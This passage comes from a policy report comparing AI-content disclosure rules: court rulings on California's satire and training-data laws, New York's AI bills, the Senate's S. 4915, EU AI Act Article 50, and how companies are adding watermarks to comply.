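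California compared its satire label to campaign-finance disclosures, which face a less strict test. Mendez rejected the comparison and wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". The ruling also cites an appeals-court principle that an unduly burdensome disclosure is invalid even if it is accurate and uncontroversial, so the truth of Torres's sentence is not enough to defend it. But Torres set no minimum size, so his disclaimer need not have filled the screen.

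California offered to drop the size rule, but Mendez held that the label requirement would still fail because it applied to jokes and not to serious fakes meant to deceive. A blanket disclaimer would avoid that problem, since it treats all speakers and opinions alike, but it would cover far more protected speech. The court objected to AB 2839 mainly because it covered too much protected speech already. Mendez also found the law unconstitutionally vague, and a bill that never defines "generative artificial intelligence" would be open to the same challenge.

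The ruling came from one trial court, and it stops California from enforcing AB 2839 only against Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff, Kelly Chang Rickert. By April 2026, a federal court had also blocked a Hawaii law that made satirists label their work, according to the Standing for Freedom Center, a conservative advocacy group. Both cases concerned political satire, and neither settles whether a state may require a small label on a deepfake not intended as a joke.

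### xAI's suit over training data

California's AB 2013 requires a different kind of disclosure: developers of generative AI systems must publish summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on December 29, 2025. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide from a group that supports the law, xAI argues that the law compels speech, forces it to reveal trade secrets, and is too vague.

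On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case proceeds. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that Bernal regarded the summaries as probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI models on the market. He therefore didn't apply strict scrutiny, but he didn't apply the lenient *Zauderer* test either, since the Supreme Court has used it only for misleading advertising. He applied *Central Hudson* instead and found it too early to decide whether the law requires more than necessary. He also warned that xAI could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case develops.

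xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied that the disclosures are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supported the state. Its page on *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for relaxed review of laws that bring out accurate information about commercial products. The court heard the case on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

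The appeal could clarify which test applies to AI disclosures, but an output label differs from a training-data summary in two ways, one that makes it harder to defend and one that makes it easier. A developer posts the summary on its own website to describe a product, while Torres's sentence would appear inside the content and could remain there when someone uses it in a poem or a campaign speech. A win for California would therefore do little to protect a blanket disclaimer outside commerce. But the sentence reveals no trade secrets and takes almost no work to write, so a short product notice could still be lawful if xAI wins because the summaries are too intrusive or too detailed.

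### New York's two bills

New York's legislature passed two AI disclosure bills in 2026. One would have required generative AI systems to display a clear and conspicuous notice on the user interface that their output "may be inaccurate". Its sponsors, Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez, introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both of them. Governor Hochul vetoed the bill on November 20 (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). It was one of 21 vetoes in a batch of 61 bills (Clark, 2026, *Full list*).

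Hochul called the bill "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and objected that it would cover artistic or expressive content that isn't meant to be factual. She said the bill "may present constitutional and pragmatic challenges". Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies had lobbied against it with similar constitutional arguments. Vanel hopes to negotiate a compromise in 2027.

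The vetoed warning concerned the reliability of AI output, whereas Torres's sentence concerns its origin. The warning would have appeared on the screen where people use the tool, so a story copied from a chatbot into a magazine would not have carried it. It was thus closer to an ordinary consumer warning, and ChatGPT already displays something similar. Hochul's objection about artistic work applies more strongly to Torres's bill, which would have put the notice on the work itself. However, her veto is a political judgement, and no court has tested the argument.

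The other bill, the FAIR News Act, would require news organisations to disclose conspicuously when they publish content that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". The Writers Guild of America backed it, as Manfredi (2026) reported in *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*. Patricia Fahy, its Senate sponsor, said in The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act Heads to Hochul for Signature* (2026) that she wanted to protect public trust in reporting.

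The main critique from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, is Calvert's *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use* (2026). Calvert expects courts to apply strict scrutiny, because the Supreme Court has long protected newspapers' editorial control over what they print. Calvert also objects that the bill never explains how much AI involvement is "substantial", which would leave the state's attorney general to decide. To enforce the rule, the attorney general could investigate how a newsroom had produced a story. Calvert doubts that a notice would increase trust much, since many people distrusted journalists before generative AI.

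The worry about investigations seems the most serious of these, because an official could use them to harass a critical newspaper even if all its stories complied. The bill handles mixed authorship better than Torres's. It exempts content eligible for copyright registration, which requires human authorship, and Calvert concedes that this exemption could cover many stories written with some AI help. But a newspaper might still have to show investigators how much of a story a person wrote.

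The FAIR News Act is much narrower than a blanket disclaimer, but it may be no easier to defend constitutionally because it targets the press. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that treating editorial disclosures like business ones is a mistake, since commercial speech is a "relatively narrow" category.

Hochul had apparently neither signed nor vetoed the FAIR News Act by early December 2026, about six months after it passed. Such delays are normal in New York, where the governor's ten days to act, not counting Sundays, start only when a bill is formally delivered to her (City & State, 2025). She can also negotiate changes in return for her signature. Calvert expects legislators in other states to introduce the same language whatever Hochul decides.

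## The Senate bill and the EU rules compared with the Torres bill

The disclosure laws that covered the most speech have faced the most legal trouble, and most legislators who followed Torres have tried to write narrower ones. The two most detailed alternatives are a Senate bill that its sponsor rewrote between 2023 and 2026, and Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which already applies.

### From S. 2691 to S. 4915

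Seven weeks after Torres introduced his bill, Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, and John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, introduced a longer one. The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2023* (2023), or S. 2691, covered text as well as images, video and audio. The notice it required had to be easy to see or hear, impossible to avoid and, as far as technically feasible, hard to remove. Content needed the notice only if AI materially altered the meaning a reasonable person would take from it, so a letter that AI had only spell-checked would not have needed one.

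The removal rule was a poor fit for text, since anyone can delete a sentence from a chatbot's reply, so the bill relied on contracts. Developers would have had to forbid users to remove the notice, and cut off anyone they had reason to believe had removed it. Under a literal reading, someone who deleted the notice from a recipe before emailing it to a cousin could have lost access to the chatbot.

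S. 2691 never became law. Schatz tried again on June 24, 2026, introducing S. 4915 with two new partners, Republican John Curtis of Utah and Democrat Mark Warner of Virginia.

The Senate bill requires labels only on "covered AI-generated content". Content is covered only if the use of AI materially alters, adds or removes meaning that a reasonable person would find in it, and a reasonable person would believe that generative AI did not make it. The bill also limits "digital content" to images, video and audio, so an essay needs no label even if AI wrote all of it. For AI text, a federal working group would only recommend ways to detect it and record its origin.

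The second test is hard to apply to a cartoon. Nobody would mistake an AI cartoon for a photograph, but many people might believe a human drew it, in which case the bill, read literally, would cover it. Elsewhere the bill calls for the working group to give examples of content "realistic enough" that a reasonable person would not necessarily assume AI made it. The word "realistic" suggests the sponsors had lifelike fakes in mind, which would exclude the cartoon.

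The two passages also set different thresholds. A viewer who doesn't know how a picture was made doesn't believe that it is free of AI, but wouldn't necessarily assume that AI made it either. This difference could matter beyond cartoons, because reasonable people may stop believing that any striking picture is real as AI pictures spread. The literal definition would then cover fewer and fewer pictures while the fakes improved.

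### Duties and penalties in the 2026 bill

The provider would have to embed in covered content both a clear and conspicuous label for people and a hidden, machine-readable disclosure that identifies the AI system, its version and the time of creation. It would also have to make sure users can get a tool to read the hidden disclosure. If someone crops out the visible label, software could restore it from the hidden disclosure.

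Large platforms, meaning those with at least 10 million monthly users in the United States or more than $1.5 billion in annual revenue, would have to label covered content that carries a machine-readable disclosure, and could not strip the disclosure out. Indicator and Rijsbosch and colleagues found in their audits that platforms left many marked files unlabelled. The requirement addresses that failure, but not fakes from open models that add no mark. Platforms would also have to make a good-faith effort to counter the "liar's dividend", the advantage someone gains by passing off real footage as AI-made.

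The bill would require anyone who offers a chatbot to identify it as one, but its definitions, read literally, leave out chatbots that only write text. It defines a chatbot as a type of generative AI system, and a generative AI system as one that creates or modifies images, video or audio. The omission looks like a mistake, because the same definition mentions textual conversation.

Under S. 4915, the Federal Trade Commission could exempt trivial content and set technical standards. Companies that followed the standards would count as compliant, a safe harbour that offers businesses certainty that Torres's bill lacked. But like Torres's bill, S. 4915 has no start date, and the working group would have about 15 months after enactment to publish standards that the machine-readable disclosures are supposed to meet.

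A separate part of the bill prohibits knowingly adding false disclosures, knowingly distributing unlabelled covered content for financial benefit, and tools designed and promoted mainly for removing disclosures. Researchers who test the marks in good faith are exempt. Someone who crops the label off a fake and posts it without comment or payment would apparently break none of these rules.

The U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general, and AI providers and platforms harmed by the tampering could sue violators. Damages would run to $2,500 per act or $25,000 per violation, and a court could triple them for repeat offenders. The bill does not give people depicted in deepfakes a right to sue.

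### Supporters, critics and progress

*Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, lists 15 endorsers, mostly consumer groups and organisations of creative workers, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The National Association of Voice Actors supports the bill because its members already find their voices cloned without disclosure. The Authors Guild praised it for telling readers whether a human wrote what they are reading. The labelling duty doesn't do that, because an AI-written book would not need a label, though an AI voice reading an audiobook might. Schatz called the bill "simple" and said that any digital content made by AI should carry a label, which is closer to Torres's bill than to his own.

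Critics have mostly attacked compulsory labels in general. FIRE's complaint about untargeted disclaimers has less force against S. 4915, because the bill covers only content that could mislead people about its origin. But the bill has no express exemption for satire, and a court that followed *Kohls v. Bonta* would probably question that omission.

*S. 4915 (119th) Congressional Activities*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, shows the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee with no hearings or amendments. The bill had apparently not moved by early December 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

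### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU rules divide transparency duties between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets each duty, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

Under the EU rules, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. One clear notice at the start is usually enough, so a person who gets twenty replies while planning a holiday would not see it on every one. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions and health advice. Providers can skip the notice where the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission interprets that exception narrowly. It covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not a help-desk chatbot.

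Providers must also put a detectable, machine-readable mark in synthetic text, images, audio and video. This doesn't apply where the AI only helps with standard editing or doesn't change the substance of the user's material. The Commission exempts grammar correction, minor polishing and translation, but not summaries or rewrites that change the style and meaning. It also exempts program code, including comments, which avoids the problems a mandatory disclaimer would cause in a source file.

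Deployers are responsible for visible labels on content. They must label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. In an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. That rule would have interfered less with Kohls's parody than California's rule, under which the label would have filled the screen.

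Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics or health. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer has to check the facts, not just the spelling, and the exemption no longer applies if AI changes the substance afterwards. Article 50 also sets a duty for systems that sort people by biometric data or read their emotions, but that duty has little to do with labelling output.

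The deployer duties don't apply to purely personal, non-professional use, which leaves a large gap. The Commission's examples of such use include a private individual who makes deepfakes and posts them on social media. A hobbyist could therefore post something like the fake Pentagon picture without a label, and only the provider's hidden mark would reveal its origin. Platforms that merely host the picture have no duty under Article 50 either, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent labels on such fakes as one way to do it.

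Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. Generative systems already on the market had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks, but their providers got no extra time for chatbot notices. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

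### How companies are complying

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on June 10, 2026, turns these duties into practical steps. Independent experts wrote it, and signing is voluntary. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, the code generally calls for providers to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique meets all the Act's requirements. Plain text can't carry metadata, so simpler rules apply to it. Providers must also offer detection tools, generally free of charge, and make their watermark detection work across companies by February 2, 2027.

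Deployers who sign the code agree to put a clear label where people first encounter the content, or a spoken notice on audio. They can use a standard EU icon. In July the Commission found the code adequate for demonstrating compliance, but signing does not provide a safe harbour like the one in S. 4915, and national authorities can still investigate signatories. Companies that don't sign have to prove by other means that they comply, and can expect more questions.

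About 190 organisations had signed by August, according to Anthropic, which also signed. The company's text watermark now covers its newest Claude models and many older ones. Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable on several of the older models if a user changes the settings that control how the model picks words. Google watermarks Gemini's text with a similar method, and OpenAI has been testing one for ChatGPT. Anthropic applies its mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. American readers receive marked text because of a European law, while the Senate bill would not cover text. Anthropic also marks translations, which the Guidelines exempt.

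In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Anda Bologa objects that a watermark doesn't show whose ideas a text contains. She describes an analyst who does a week's research in a second language and then has AI polish the English. Every word of the finished report may be the machine's, even though the analyst did all the thinking. An employer could wrongly conclude that the analyst didn't write the report, and a recruiter could discount a cover letter for the same reason. Bologa accepts that there are good reasons to mark fake recordings and photographs, which deceive people about whether an event happened.

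Her example is convincing, but she goes too far when she says a mark cannot distinguish text that AI wrote from text it only checked for grammar, since light proofreading seldom leaves a detectable mark. The risk is greatest when AI has rewritten a person's draft and the reader treats a positive result as proof of cheating. For now, schools face this risk more than recruiters do, because Anthropic lists educational organisations among those eligible to use its detector.

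### Five items under three sets of rules

The table shows how Torres's bill, S. 4915 and Article 50 apply to the same five items. It assumes the Torres disclaimer covers AI editing as well as AI writing, which is unclear from the bill.

| Item | Torres bill (H.R. 3831) | Senate bill (S. 4915) | EU (Article 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's recipe | Disclaimer on the recipe | No label on the recipe; notice that the user is talking to a chatbot | Chatbot notice and a hidden mark in the text |
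| A grammar-corrected email | Disclaimer, though a person wrote the email | Nothing | Nothing |
| A realistic fake of a politician | Disclaimer | Visible label and hidden mark from the provider; large platforms must display a label if the mark survives | Hidden mark from the provider; visible label from a professional deployer |
| An AI cartoon | Disclaimer | Unclear | Hidden mark; normally no visible label |
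| A news article drafted by AI and edited by a journalist | Disclaimer on the draft; unclear whether the newspaper must keep it | Nothing | Hidden mark in the draft; no visible label after proper editorial review |

If the user copies the recipe into a cookery forum, the hidden watermark goes with it, but a detector might not find it because a list of ingredients and quantities leaves the model few choices of wording. The low stakes are a fair reason for the Senate bill to ignore recipes.

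All three would require disclosure of the fake video of the politician, but they would apply to different people. In the EU, a campaign that publishes the video has to label it, but a private prankster doesn't. S. 4915 would require the provider to add the label when the video is made, whoever the user is, which seems better for a fake that begins as a joke and then spreads. This works only if the provider obeys the law. The EU rule still applies to a campaign that used a non-compliant tool, because the campaign must label the video itself.

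The rules differ most on the news article. Torres's bill depends on where the words came from, so it would require the same blunt disclaimer however much the journalist changed. The EU rule doesn't require the newspaper to disclose that AI wrote the first draft if a person checked the article and takes responsibility for it. Readers may still want to know, as supporters of New York's FAIR News Act argue.

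### Two House proposals

Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, reintroduced the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act in April 2026 with Don Beyer and James Moylan, a Republican from Guam. S&P Global (2026) reported that the bill would require machine-readable disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and make large platforms show that information to users. For text, it provides only for federal guidelines on identification and labelling. Companies that followed industry guidelines approved by the FTC would count as compliant. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, endorsed the bill. So did the Authors Guild, although the bill's disclosure requirement would not cover AI-written books either.

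Rep. Zoe Lofgren introduced the Voluntary Consumer AI Disclosure Pilot Act on the day S. 4915 appeared. She agreed that people should sometimes know when they are dealing with AI, but rejected "one-size-fits-all labels that individuals ignore or misunderstand". Her office did not mention Torres, but the single fixed sentence in his bill closely fits that description. Her pilot would have experts from companies, universities, civil society and government work out where a disclosure is useful, what it should say and how often people should see it. Torres's bill fixed the wording before anyone had studied those questions. But Congress would learn little from a voluntary pilot about companies that prefer not to disclose, since they have no reason to take part.
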